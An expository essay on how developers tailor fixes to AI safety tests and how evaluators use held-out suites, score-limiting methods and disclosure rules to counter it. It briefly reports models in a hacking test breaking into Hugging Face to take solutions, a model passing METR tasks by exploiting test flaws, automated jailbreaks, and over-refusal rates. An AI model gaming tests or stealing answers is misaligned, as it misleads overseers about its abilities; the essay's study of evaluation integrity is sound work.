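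Under the standard, vendors may not revise a product during a test with the specific intent of affecting the result. They may still release general improvements for users, but should tell the tester about significant ones. The standard also calls it unfair to show the test samples to some vendors in advance but not others. A tester who knows that a vendor has seen samples in advance should report this with the results.

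These rules have gaps. Vendors may ask the tester to keep some disclosures confidential, and vendors that decline to take part formally can appear in the results without disclosing anything. The more important gap for pre-test fixes is that vendors don't have to report differences that come from routine updates. A vendor that learns how a laboratory tests, makes a narrow repair and sends it to all users as an ordinary update may have nothing to disclose. The same would be true of developer A in the earlier example, because A released the same model that the evaluator tested.

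Narrow updates can nevertheless be valuable in antivirus software. If a vendor adds the signature of one new virus to its product, the update may stop nothing else, but it protects every user who encounters that virus. The product's test score can still be accurate if the laboratory tests with a large enough sample of the malware that users face.

The standard is still in use. AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026) follows a later version of it. In September 2026, AMTSO also adopted guidelines for testing agentic security products, according to its *Documents* page.

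### Repairs made in front of the tester

MITRE, an American nonprofit, lets vendors repair their products during its evaluations of security software and marks the affected results. Its staff imitate the methods of a known hacking group, one step at a time, and record which steps each product detects. Vendors usually learn months beforehand which group MITRE will imitate and can study public reports about that group's methods.

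If a product misses a step, the vendor may change its configuration and MITRE can repeat the step. If the product then detects it, MITRE records the detection but labels it as the result of a configuration change. The vendor makes the change openly and MITRE publishes the label with the result, so nobody has to catch the vendor making the change.

The label also indicates whether the vendor collected additional data, changed the logic for identifying suspicious activity, or displayed information that the product already had but did not show. Readers can judge these changes differently, because a display change suggests that the product had already recorded the attack, while a new detection rule might recognise only the exact step that MITRE had just carried out.

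In the following invented example, two products face the same 100 steps.

| Product | Detected at first | Detected after configuration changes |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 95 |
| Y | 88 | 90 |

A customer that will run the product as delivered should probably prefer Y. A customer whose staff can make similar changes may prefer X, provided the changes also work against other attacks. If MITRE published only the right-hand column, neither customer could tell that the ranking depended on repairs.

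Success on a second attempt at the same step shows that the repair worked on a known failure (r), but not that it works on others (g). MITRE's labels also leave out repairs that vendors make before the evaluation starts. Suppose two vendors make the same repair, one a week before the evaluation and the other halfway through. Only the second gets a label, so its product looks weaker. This gives vendors a reason to make as many repairs as possible beforehand, when nobody is recording them.

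### Patches that stop the known exploit

A vendor usually tests a security patch by running the exploit, the input that revealed the fault, against the repaired program. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) measured how often AI-written patches that pass this test also pass a broader one. They had three generations of Anthropic's Claude models write patches for 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects. These patches change program code, while the repairs discussed earlier change a model's own behaviour, but both allow a comparison between a targeted failure and nearby cases.

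For each bug, Le and colleagues ran the known exploit ten times against the patched program. They then ran the project's existing tests, and finally the tests its developers had written when they fixed the bug themselves. The developers' tests check how the program behaves on inputs close to the one that triggered the bug.

| Model | Known exploit blocked | Existing tests passed | Developers' tests passed |
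|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7's patches blocked the exploit in nearly every case, but about a third of the patches that did so failed the developers' tests. Almost all patches passed the existing tests, so those tests did little to expose the faulty ones. Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets used in this field and found that three check only whether a patch stops the known exploit.

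The three models rank in the same order on both measures, but the results show how large the gap between a narrow test and a broader one can be, even when no one is trying to deceive the tester.

A patched program can fail its developers' tests even when it is no longer vulnerable. In one case, a function in the programming language PHP crashed when it received a number and an empty list. The developers' patch stopped the crash and still let the function combine numbers with text, as PHP intends. A more defensive patch also blocked the known exploit, but it made the function reject some of those legitimate combinations, which users needed. An AI model may similarly start to refuse harmless requests after a crude safety fix. The pass rate on developers' tests therefore doesn't distinguish repairs that are too narrow from repairs that block too much.

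#### What happens when the repairer sees the test

Le and colleagues also measured how much seeing the exploit beforehand helps. For the 62 bugs in programs written in Go, the exploit was a short, readable program. Showing it to Sonnet 4.0 raised the number of bugs for which the model blocked the exploit from 43 (69.4%) to 59 (95.2%). The number for which it passed the developers' tests rose only from 26 (41.9%) to 30 (48.4%). Seeing the test in advance thus improved the score on that test four times as much as the score on nearby cases. The smaller gain could be due to chance, because the researchers ran each condition only once.

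For the 25 bugs in C and C++ programs, seeing the exploit changed neither score. Most of these exploits were raw data files, which reveal little about the cause of a crash, and the bug descriptions already contained a report of where the program had failed. Whether advance access to a test distorts its result may therefore depend on how much a developer can learn from the test items. An AI developer learns much more about the trick behind a jailbreak from a readable prompt than from a list of failed item numbers.

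### Which fixes should count in a comparison

The intent behind a change is hard to establish and a poor guide to whether users benefit, which weakens the case for banning changes made with a particular test in mind. Compiler engineers can produce a narrow optimisation without meaning to, and a vendor that cares only about its MITRE result may still make its product better at stopping attacks. The timing of a change is no better a guide, because it doesn't affect how much the change helps users.

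The cases support asking instead whether ordinary users receive the change and how much it helps them outside the test.

| Change | Do ordinary users get it? | Does it help outside the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Qihoo's engine setting | Not by default | Only users who switch it on |
| Tencent's list of programs to skip | Yes | Hardly, and it may do harm |
| Intel's compiler optimisation | Yes | Rarely |
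| Developer A's fix, with little carry-over | Yes | Somewhat |

An evaluator can exclude Qihoo's change by testing the version users receive. To exclude Tencent's and Intel's changes, the evaluator has to test on independent material, such as renamed files or unrelated programs. SPEC's method of switching an optimisation on and off isolates the effect of that one change, and nobody has to prove a motive.

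Developer A's fix is the difficult case, and probably the most common one in AI. It helped users a little, so it would easily pass a rule that required only some benefit outside the test, but A would still wrongly rank ahead of developer B. A minimum standard like SPEC's can therefore exclude fixes that do almost nothing outside the test, but it can't correct a ranking of developers whose fixes all help users at least a little.

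For those fixes, publishing two results is more informative than deciding whether to allow the change. SPEC's base and peak scores and MITRE's labels both let a vendor benefit from its work while showing how much of the result depends on it. To tell whether A deserves its higher rank, a reader would need results from before and after the fix, on both the original test and independent cases. Compiler engineers can get the "before" result by turning an optimisation off. Retraining an AI model can't be turned off in the same way, so an evaluator would need a snapshot from before the fix, which the developer may not have kept or be willing to share.

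## Held-out test suites

If a developer won't share a snapshot from before its fix, the evaluator can still try to keep the developer from aiming fixes at the test by keeping the test items secret. In the earlier example, developer A ranked ahead of the safer developer B because A knew 80% of its failures on the test but only 10% of those in use. If a held-out suite reduced the share of test failures A knew to 10% as well, A would fail 16.4% of the test, its true rate in use, and B would rank first with 12%.

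### What developers know without seeing the items

Keeping test items secret seldom lowers the known share that far on its own, because a developer can know about a failure without having seen the item that exposes it. Evaluators usually publish their hazard categories and grading rules, since readers couldn't interpret a score without them. Developers also learn the style of the items from published samples and earlier editions of the test.

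Suppose A's known share is 80%, with 30 points coming from having seen the items and another 40 from knowing the evaluator's favourite tricks. Hiding the items removes only the 30 points.

| Test given to developer A | Known share on the test | A's failure rate | B's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published items | 80% | 5.2% | 12% |
| Hidden items, familiar tricks | 50% | 10% | 12% |
| Hidden items, unfamiliar tricks | 10% | 16.4% | 12% |

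If the held-out items use familiar tricks, developer A still wrongly ranks first. The ranking is correct only when tricks A already knows make up less than 37.5% of the test, so the evaluator has to vary the tricks as well as hide the items.

An evaluator could also hide how much each hazard counts towards the score. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) reviews economic models of such secrecy. In one model, a person has to spread effort across several tasks because they don't know which of two sets of weights will determine their reward. Hiding the weights can work better than any open scheme if the person dislikes risk and knows better than the examiner which tasks will be easy. A developer in that position would have reason to make broader fixes, but readers couldn't tell what the score meant until the evaluator revealed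 the weights.

### Practice and official prompts in AILuminate

MLCommons, a nonprofit whose members include many AI companies, runs a safety test for chatbots called AILuminate. The test has a practice set of prompts for developers and a hidden set for official scores. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILuminate* that each set contains 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazard categories such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Some prompts ask for harmful help directly, and others use simple excuses, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

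MLCommons gives developers the full practice set on request and keeps the official set confidential. It also has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set to check whether models do worse on new material. The grader, a group of AI models that judge the answers jointly, is secret too. A developer that had the grader could use it to filter its own chatbot's answers and get a perfect score, even if the chatbot wasn't perfectly safe.

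MLCommons' rules discourage techniques that raise the score without a matching gain in safety. For example, a developer may not study the topics in the hazard categories and tune its system to refuse questions about them. If it advertises a result, the system it offers must have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the one MLCommons tested. MLCommons checks compliance partly through developers' own declarations, and even an accidental violation can lead to a permanent ban. The licence for the sample prompts forbids training on them, but MLCommons did not include canaries, pieces of marker text that can later reveal whether a model trained on the data.

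Developers may still use the practice prompts to find weaknesses. MLCommons' *Technical Users* recommends one practice test for repeated in-house work on a system and another, which uses the secret grader, for preparing a system for the official test. This guidance encourages developers to make fixes before the official test, although every developer receives the same guidance.

MLCommons calls the second practice test "a very close approximation to the official test" but doesn't report how much scores on the two differ. A small difference would suggest that developers hadn't memorised the practice prompts. It wouldn't show that their fixes were broad, because MLCommons drew both sets of prompts at random from the same pool. Suppliers could also write several variants of one trick, so both sets may contain variants of the same trick, and a fix for it would raise both scores.

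The two descriptions also differ on which prompts are public. Ghosh and colleagues say the published sample is a tenth of the practice set, while the user page describes the 1,200 prompts in the demonstration test as a sample of the official test. If the user page is right, a tenth of the official test is no longer secret.

Any fixed list of prompts, even a hidden one, can also miss failures that an attacker would find by adapting prompts to the model. In a preliminary study for AILuminate, the company PRISM Eval used an automated attacker that adjusted its prompts to each model. The prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps, and techniques that worked on one model often worked less well on others. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert attacker would cause far more failures than AILuminate records.

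### Scale AI's first-exposure rule

Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluation services, ranks models on private prompts. Under the rule in *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), a model normally qualifies only the first time its developer has any model tested on those prompts, because the developer may have the prompts in its API logs after that. Scale AI makes exceptions for major launches when it thinks the risk is low, but it greys out those entries and notes the risk beside them.

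The first leaderboards covered coding, mathematics, instruction following and several languages. The same rule would suit a safety test, but it would use up prompts quickly. If a developer released six models in a year, the evaluator would need six sets of prompts to test them. If one set was harder than another, the developer's scores would change even if its models were equally safe. To compare developers fairly, the evaluator would have to test all of their current models on each new set at about the same time.

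The rule also covers only exposure to particular prompts, but a developer that has seen one set can prepare for the style of the next. Truong and colleagues raise a related concern that the training data Scale AI sells to developers may resemble the tasks it uses to test their models. This would give Scale AI's customers an advantage even if they had never seen a test prompt.

### How a hidden suite wears out

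A developer can learn from a hidden suite without seeing its items, because each score gives it a little information. Suppose B tries 40 small changes and receives an exact score for each on a suite of 1,000 items. Each change alters the results on four random items, with equal chances of turning a failure into a pass or a pass into a failure, and B keeps only the changes that raise its score. Each attempt gains 0.75 passes on average, so 40 attempts gain 30. B's users are no safer, but its failure rate on the suite falls from 12% to about 9%.

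#### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents a method called Thresholdout, which lets an organiser answer many questions about the same hidden data. Applied to a safety test, it would work like this:

1. The evaluator gives the developer a practice set and keeps a hidden set of the same kind. It chooses a tolerance, say 2 percentage points, and a budget, say 20 answers.
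2. Whenever the developer submits a version, the evaluator measures the failure rate on both sets.
3. If the two rates differ by less than the tolerance, the evaluator reports the practice rate, which the developer could have measured itself.
4. If they differ by more, the evaluator reports the hidden rate with some random noise added and deducts one answer from the budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the evaluator stops answering until it has a new hidden set.

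The evaluator also adds noise to the comparison in the third and fourth steps, so the developer can't deduce the exact hidden rate from the type of answer it gets.

Suppose a version fails 6% of the practice set and 7.1% of the hidden set. The evaluator reports 6%, and the budget stays at 20 answers. The developer then tunes the model to the practice prompts until it fails only 2% of them, but it still fails 6.8% of the hidden ones. The evaluator now reports roughly 7%, and 19 answers remain. A developer can therefore submit many versions while using little of the budget, as long as it doesn't overfit to the practice set.

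#### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a simpler method for public competitions, where organisers had mostly relied on rounding scores and limiting how often people could submit. The organiser scores each new version on the hidden set and compares the result with the participant's best published score. If the new version is better by more than a fixed margin, the organiser publishes its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise the old score stays. With a margin of 1 percentage point, a developer might see the following.

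| Submission | Failure rate on the hidden set | Published rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.3% | 12% |
| 2 | 11.4% | 12% |
| 3 | 10.8% | 11% |
| 4 | 11.9% | 11% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 10% |

Under this method, B could not tell from the published rate which of its 40 small changes to keep, because each moves the score by at most 0.4 points.

A participant with several accounts can extract more information about the hidden items. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden items the Ladder needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. It also grows with the cube of the precision required, so halving the permitted error takes about eight times as many items. A developer that tested dozens of anonymous variants, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, would similarly increase the number of hidden items a safety suite needs.

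Coarse reporting also hides real differences. Leading models may fail only 1% or 2% of a test, so a margin of 1 point would make most of them look equal. AILuminate's published grades have a similar effect. A chatbot is "Good" if its failure rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of a reference system. If the reference failed 10% of the time, A at 5.2% and B at 12% would both be "Good". These grades would not lead readers to wrongly prefer A, but would not show them that B was safer.

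Both methods limit only what a developer can learn from scores, so they don't correct for a fix that works on every test item of a kind the developer already knows.

#### Items sent through a developer's own interface

An evaluator who tests a model through an API has to send the developer every prompt in readable form. Developers can promise not to keep the prompts, but *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that some may still leak into later training by accident.

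One technical safeguard that has been tried is a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Before sending anything, the developer and the evaluator each check a signed fingerprint of the software inside. The developer then sends the model and the evaluator sends the prompts, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

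Google DeepMind announced the pilot in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, an institute that audits AI systems, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate reserve prompts that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model on its own private prompts. Trask and colleagues give no safety scores, so the pilot shows that the method can be carried out, but not whether secrecy changed the result.

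The protection was also incomplete. It depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against the evaluator, and here Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. Google's services also verified the software fingerprint, and AVERI had to accept some proprietary Google code that it couldn't inspect. Computing costs were a small obstacle compared with legal agreements and code review, which Trask and colleagues found now take up most of the effort.

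A held-out test also has to stay secret from the models taking it. OpenAI (2026) reported that in July 2026, models taking a hacking test broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face and took test solutions from its production database.

### How much hidden items change the results

New test items can lower scores sharply without changing the ranking much. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image-recognition programs. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the programs that did better on the old images mostly did better on the new ones too. Recht and colleagues thought the new images were slightly harder and found little sign that researchers had overfitted to the old ones. The programs' makers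 also all had the same access to the public data, so none had much of an advantage.

Scores dropped less evenly on GSM1k, a private set of school arithmetic problems that Scale AI modelled on a public one. Several model families did up to 13% worse on the private problems, according to *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai legal benchmark that cites the result. The strongest models of the time lost little. The public problems had therefore inflated some developers' scores more than others', which can change a ranking.

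Newer tests of what models can do also give mixed results. *GIM* (2026) compared 47 model configurations on public and private tasks. The two sets of scores correlated at about 0.97 and gave essentially the same ranking. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, has 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. Most models scored higher on the public half, and the average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's and 4.8 for Anthropic's. With these average gaps, an OpenAI model that led an Anthropic model by less than 3.6 points on the public half would have trailed it on the private half.

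Training on the public tasks could produce this pattern, but so could a chance difference between the halves that suited some developers' models. The comparison includes few models, and MCP-Atlas describes the gaps as a reason to look more closely but does not call them evidence of contamination.

#### Evidence from safety tests

The medical safety benchmark *First, do NOHARM* (2025) shows what blatant preparation would look like. Its makers released 30% of their cases and kept 70% private, then built two systems that cheated on purpose. One was a model that received the released cases and the experts' recommendations along with each question, and the other was a smaller model trained on the released material. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly lower on the private ones. Comparing the two scores can therefore catch a developer whose model has memorised answers, but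 it would be much less likely to catch one that had fixed the kinds of mistake that occur in both the public and private cases.

Larger gaps appear when the new items differ in kind. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models, which screen requests for harmful content. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it scored 91.0% on prompts from public collections and 33.8% on new ones. For Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the gap was 6.5 points.

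Young suggests that the models may have trained on the public prompts. But the new prompts also used different tactics, such as presenting a harmful request as business research, so some of the drop probably came from harder prompts. There were also only 145 new prompts. A customer who expects attacks like the new ones should worry about Qwen3Guard's drop whatever its cause, but an evaluator can't tell from this comparison how much of the drop came from narrow preparation.

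*SSP-Bench* (2026) compares fixed safety tests with a test whose prompts are newly generated by a program. The average score on fixed tests of whether models refuse harmful requests had a correlation of 0.73 with the score on the generated test. Individual fixed tests had lower correlations, one of them close to zero. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% for safety on the generated test but answered only 78–84% of the harmless prompts. Held-out suites therefore need harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones as much as public suites do.

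The correlation in SSP-Bench is well below GIM's 0.97. GIM's private tasks resembled its public ones, while SSP-Bench compared tests that different people had designed in different ways. Such tests normally disagree somewhat, even if no developer has prepared for either. Still, the contrast fits the example of developer A, where hiding familiar items changed the score less than switching to unfamiliar ones.

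### Giving every model the same preparation

An evaluator can use the train-before-test method mentioned earlier, giving every model the same training before scoring it, instead of trying to stop developers from preparing.

Preparing models equally before testing can make related tests agree. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* reports that two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, ranked the same models quite differently at first, but much more similarly after equal preparation. Two benchmarks whose rankings already agreed still agreed afterward. The preparation was a form of reinforcement learning that needs no separate training examples, which avoids part of the problem of choosing fair ones.

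Scoring retrained models can also make a correct safety ranking wrong. Suppose A's fix carries over fully, so its model fails 2% of the time in use, while B has fixed nothing and its model fails 12% of the time. If the evaluator gave B's model the same fix, it would fail only 1.2% of the time and rank first. But B's customers would still receive the unfixed model, and A would not get the credit it deserves for its safety work.

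Equal preparation suits a company that plans to do its own safety training on an open model, because it wants to know which model will be safest after the same training. For closed models, the evaluator would need the developer's permission to retrain them. Training on test-like material could also make a model more likely to classify a prompt as a test.

An evaluator could instead give all developers the same practice items and the same amount of time to prepare. A developer that prepared well would keep the credit, and its customers would receive the repaired model.

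### What secrecy costs

Keeping test items private stops outsiders from checking them. Truong and colleagues note that researchers can't repeat Scale AI's tests, study particular errors or confirm that no model has seen the prompts. Developers can't challenge mistakes either. When OpenAI tested Claude, its staff found that the automatic grader had misjudged many of the answers. They could find this only because they had access to the questions and answers.

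Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the test items private but publishing everything about how the test works. They base this on the SAT, an American university entrance exam whose organisers keep the live questions secret but publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. An AI evaluator could likewise publish how well its scores predict failures in use, if developers shared the necessary data.

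A trusted third party can also check secret items. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests AI agents for discrimination, lets auditors check its private section without seeing the items. The paper says its safeguards protect against contamination but not against every form of gaming. *LLM Olympiad* (2026), a proposal for sealed AI exams, acknowledges that secrecy requires trusted organisers and rules on conflicts of interest, and that these can fail.

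Secrecy also has a drawback for users, because developers can't fix failures they don't know about. If a hidden suite reveals 20 ways to get a model's help with a weapon and the evaluator publishes only a percentage, all 20 will probably still work after the test. Britain's AI Security Institute made OpenAI's safeguards stronger by describing in detail what it had found.

### One part for repair, another for comparison

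An evaluator can avoid much of this conflict by dividing its suite into a repair part and a comparison part. It shows developers the repair items along with their models' answers, and keeps the comparison items secret for ranking. NitiBench+ adds a third part, a reserve that replaces the hidden test if it leaks. Its published and hidden parts were sampled to be similar, so evaluators can treat a model that does much better on the published part as having seen it.

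The two parts should differ more than that when they are used to measure safety fixes. If the evaluator divides individual items at random, different versions of the same trick will end up in both parts, and a fix for the trick will raise both scores. The evaluator should group the items by trick or scenario and assign each whole group to one part. A developer might then see the screenplay prompts but not the poems. The benchmark that Chen and colleagues hid from their automated repair agents served a similar purpose.

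The evaluator tests every model on both parts, then gives all developers the repair part at the same time. After a fixed period, it tests the new versions on both parts again. In this invented example, A and another developer, E, start with equally safe models.

| Developer | Repair part, before | Repair part, after | Comparison part, before | Comparison part, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 2% | 20% | 18% |
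| E | 20% | 2% | 20% | 6% |

Both developers removed 90% of the failures they were shown, but A's fix removed only 10% of the other failures, while E's removed 70%. g can therefore be estimated from the comparison part but not from the repair part. The estimate applies to the kinds of failures the evaluator tests for, and g may be lower for ordinary users.

The evaluator can't keep every hidden failure secret. If a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent in response to a comparison item, the evaluator should tell the developer immediately and warn other developers whose models fail in the same way. It can then move that whole group of items to the repair part and substitute a group from the reserve. Reserve items that test for serious failures will run out fastest, so the evaluator needs to write more of them from the start.

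Splitting the suite also makes the ranking less precise. With 2,000 independent items, the standard error for a model that fails 12% of the time is about 0.7 percentage points. If only half of those items are used for the comparison, it rises to about 1 point. Grouping the items by trick increases it further.

The "before" columns also don't show whether developers made fixes before the first test. If A had already trained its model against the evaluator's favourite tricks, the model would start with a low failure rate on both parts, and the table wouldn't show why.

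## Disclosing fixes made before a test

A developer knows which fixes it made before a test and could publish them along with the score. A useful disclosure would let readers judge how much the fixes raised the score and how much they helped users.

### What a reader needs to know

The table shows what developers A and B from the earlier example would disclose if they answered fully. In this version of the example, the evaluator also ran a held-out suite of unfamiliar tricks, and A knew in advance about only 10% of its model's failures on that suite.

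| Entry | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested and version released | The same | The same |
| What the developer knew of the test, and when | The evaluator's usual tricks, three months ahead | The hazard categories, three months ahead |
| What it changed, and for which failures | Trained the model to resist those tricks | Nothing |
| Failure rate on the main test, before and after | 20%, then 5.2% | 12%, no change |
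| Failure rate on unseen, unfamiliar items, before and after | 20%, then 16.4% | 12%, no change |
| Whether outsiders retested the final version | Yes | Yes |

The entry on versions doesn't help here, because A released the model that the evaluator tested. A's advance knowledge and targeted training are reasons for suspicion, but a developer whose fix worked just as well outside the test could truthfully give the same two answers.

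The main test results show that without the fix, A would have ranked behind B instead of first. If the original failure rates on the test were close to those in use, the fix must have removed more than 40% of A's failures in use for A to be safer than B. The main test can't show whether it did, because A's failure rate there would have dropped steeply whether or not the fix worked as well in use.

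Only the results on unfamiliar items show the reversal, with A at 16.4% and B at 12%. Those results are believable because outsiders ran the retest. Otherwise, A could choose the items itself, or try several sets and report the best result.

Vague answers would defeat the purpose of disclosure, because "improved safety training" could describe almost any change to a model. A developer could more usefully write that in March it trained the model on 4,000 requests for weapons advice disguised as screenplay writing, after its own staff found that this disguise worked in 30% of attempts.

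A developer can also know what a test contains without readers realizing it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute used malicious queries provided by OpenAI to test GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests. The institute still found a universal jailbreak that worked across those queries. If the model had refused them all, readers would have needed to know who supplied them to judge how much the result meant.

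This kind of disclosure has precedents. MITRE labels results that vendors improved during its evaluations, and AMTSO's standard requires vendors to report some differences between tested and released products. Neither covers ordinary fixes made before testing. Among AI developers, Anthropic came close to such disclosure when it described the fault behind many of Apollo's findings on Claude Opus 4, but it had no Apollo results for the final model.

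### An audit of what developers reported

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2025) examined whether developers reported how their models behaved both with and without safeguards. It found that most reported only one of the two.

| Developer and model | Reported without safeguards | Reported with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, on "low-refusal" versions | No |
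| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, with few details |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen 2.5 | No | Basic results only |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No | No |

Even the reported results were hard to compare. Anthropic didn't define "low-refusal", and Google said Gemini refused more often than earlier models but gave no rates. Some of the models Meta tested "without guardrails" still refused requests, according to the longer paper, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025).

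Bowen and colleagues then showed how having both results helps a reader. They had no access to models without safeguards, so they estimated dangerous knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough that the models would answer them. They also had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a filter classified as unsafe, and counted how often each model complied.

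OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had the most knowledge, answering 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while the other three complied with 10–15%. Readers need both results to see that o1 complied less often than GPT-4o but would be much more dangerous than Claude or Gemini if its safeguards failed. The test was too small to rank o1, Claude and Gemini on compliance, since each complied with only four to six requests.

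#### Why this would not reveal a pre-test fix

Bowen and colleagues use "pre-mitigation" for a model with no safeguards, not for one that lacks only its latest fix. Suppose A's model fails 90% of the test with no safeguards, 20% after ordinary safety training and 5.2% after the pre-test fix. If A followed their recommendation, it would publish only the 90% and 5.2% figures. Readers would learn that A's safeguards together greatly reduced failures on the test, but not that A had ranked behind B until it trained against the evaluator's usual tricks.

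The audit describes models from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since filled some of the gaps. For malicious coding requests, Anthropic reported Opus 4's scores with and without safeguards. By November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had reported giving outside evaluators versions with no filters or safety training. xAI also said it released the same version that went through its final round of safety tests.

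Results from before and after a particular fix appear to be much rarer. In one example, Anthropic compared how early and final versions of Opus 4 handled harmful system prompts, but it ran that test itself.

### Reporting standards

Several organizations published guidance on reporting AI evaluations in 2025 and 2026, but none of it appears to specifically cover disclosing pre-test fixes. It mostly concerns what the evaluator did and which system was tested, with little on what the developer did beforehand.

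The closest guidance on disclosing fixes made before a test is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union. It advises evaluators who adjust their own procedure between runs to record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. A developer could report the same three things about a pre-test fix, but the paper doesn't recommend this, and it excludes safeguard testing from its scope.

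OpenAI's playbook recommends that evaluators specify the model, its safeguards, the tools it could use and the effort they spent on the test. They should also explain how they checked for distortions such as contamination, which the playbook defines to include training on close variants of the test items. That definition probably wouldn't cover a developer that found the screenplay trick through its own testing and wrote its own training examples.

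A safety evaluator could publish two scores, one with a developer's fix and one without it. The playbook gives a similar example from METR, which first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting flaws in the test. Without those passes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Readers who see both figures know how much the result depends on the disputed passes.

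*Audit Cards* (2025) draws on 28 earlier works to propose a checklist of the context that readers of an audit need. Its six headings are who the auditors were, what they covered, their methods, their access and resources, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed the work. An evaluator could mention pre-test fixes under process integrity. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends specifying the configuration tested, which identifies the model but not the fixes that produced it.

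The evaluator SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, and adds further rules. It asks for model snapshots as close as possible to the released configuration and discloses which ones it received. Developers may not train on any part of its tests, and it gives them only summary scores so that they can't tune their models to particular tasks. It also keeps some tasks private and regularly compares results on those tasks with results on the rest. These measures make it harder to tailor a fix to the tests, and the comparison could expose some narrow fixes. But SecureBio's published rules don't require developers to disclose to it what they fixed before testing.

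Official templates could still include an entry on fixes. NIST, the American standards agency, asked for comments on draft practices for benchmark tests in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July 2026 it circulated draft templates for public AI documentation, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). An account of a discussion among evaluators, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists what evaluators should share and how flexible report templates should be among the open questions.

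### What the rules require

#### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code comes closest to requiring disclosure. Companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risks, normally by the time they put the model on the market. The report must describe the released versions, "including differences in systemic risk mitigations and systemic risks", and explain how test scores compare "across the model versions".

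Signatories must also describe every safety measure they applied and its limitations. One limitation the code gives as an example is that "training on examples of undesirable model behaviour" may make such behaviour harder to identify later. Kutasov and colleagues had the same worry about training Claude on scenarios that resembled the test. So a signatory that made this kind of fix before a test should probably tell the AI Office about the training and its drawback.

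A would not have to say that it made the fix shortly before an outside test, which failures prompted it, or what A knew about the test. It could also argue that a snapshot from before the fix was unfinished work, so it did not have to compare that snapshot's scores. A would therefore probably have to reveal that it trained against certain jailbreaks, but not the 20% and 5.2% figures that would show how much its rank depended on that training.

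External evaluators may learn more because, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must give them relevant training data and past evaluation results, either of which could reveal a fix. The public learns less because signatories publish only summaries of their reports, do so only where necessary, and may remove sensitive commercial information. The code is therefore more useful to a regulator deciding whether one model is acceptable than to a customer comparing several.

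#### American state laws

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. None of these items expressly covers fixes made before a test. Developer A could report that an outside evaluator had tested its model and found a failure rate of 5.2%, without mentioning that the rate was 20% before the fix.

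*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that without a strong requirement for outside verification, California may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. An undisclosed fix that slightly improved a score would hardly count as one. But the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that California still has to decide how to apply the law, including how much detail developers' safety frameworks should contain. The state could encourage developers to explain in those frameworks how they record fixes made before outside tests.

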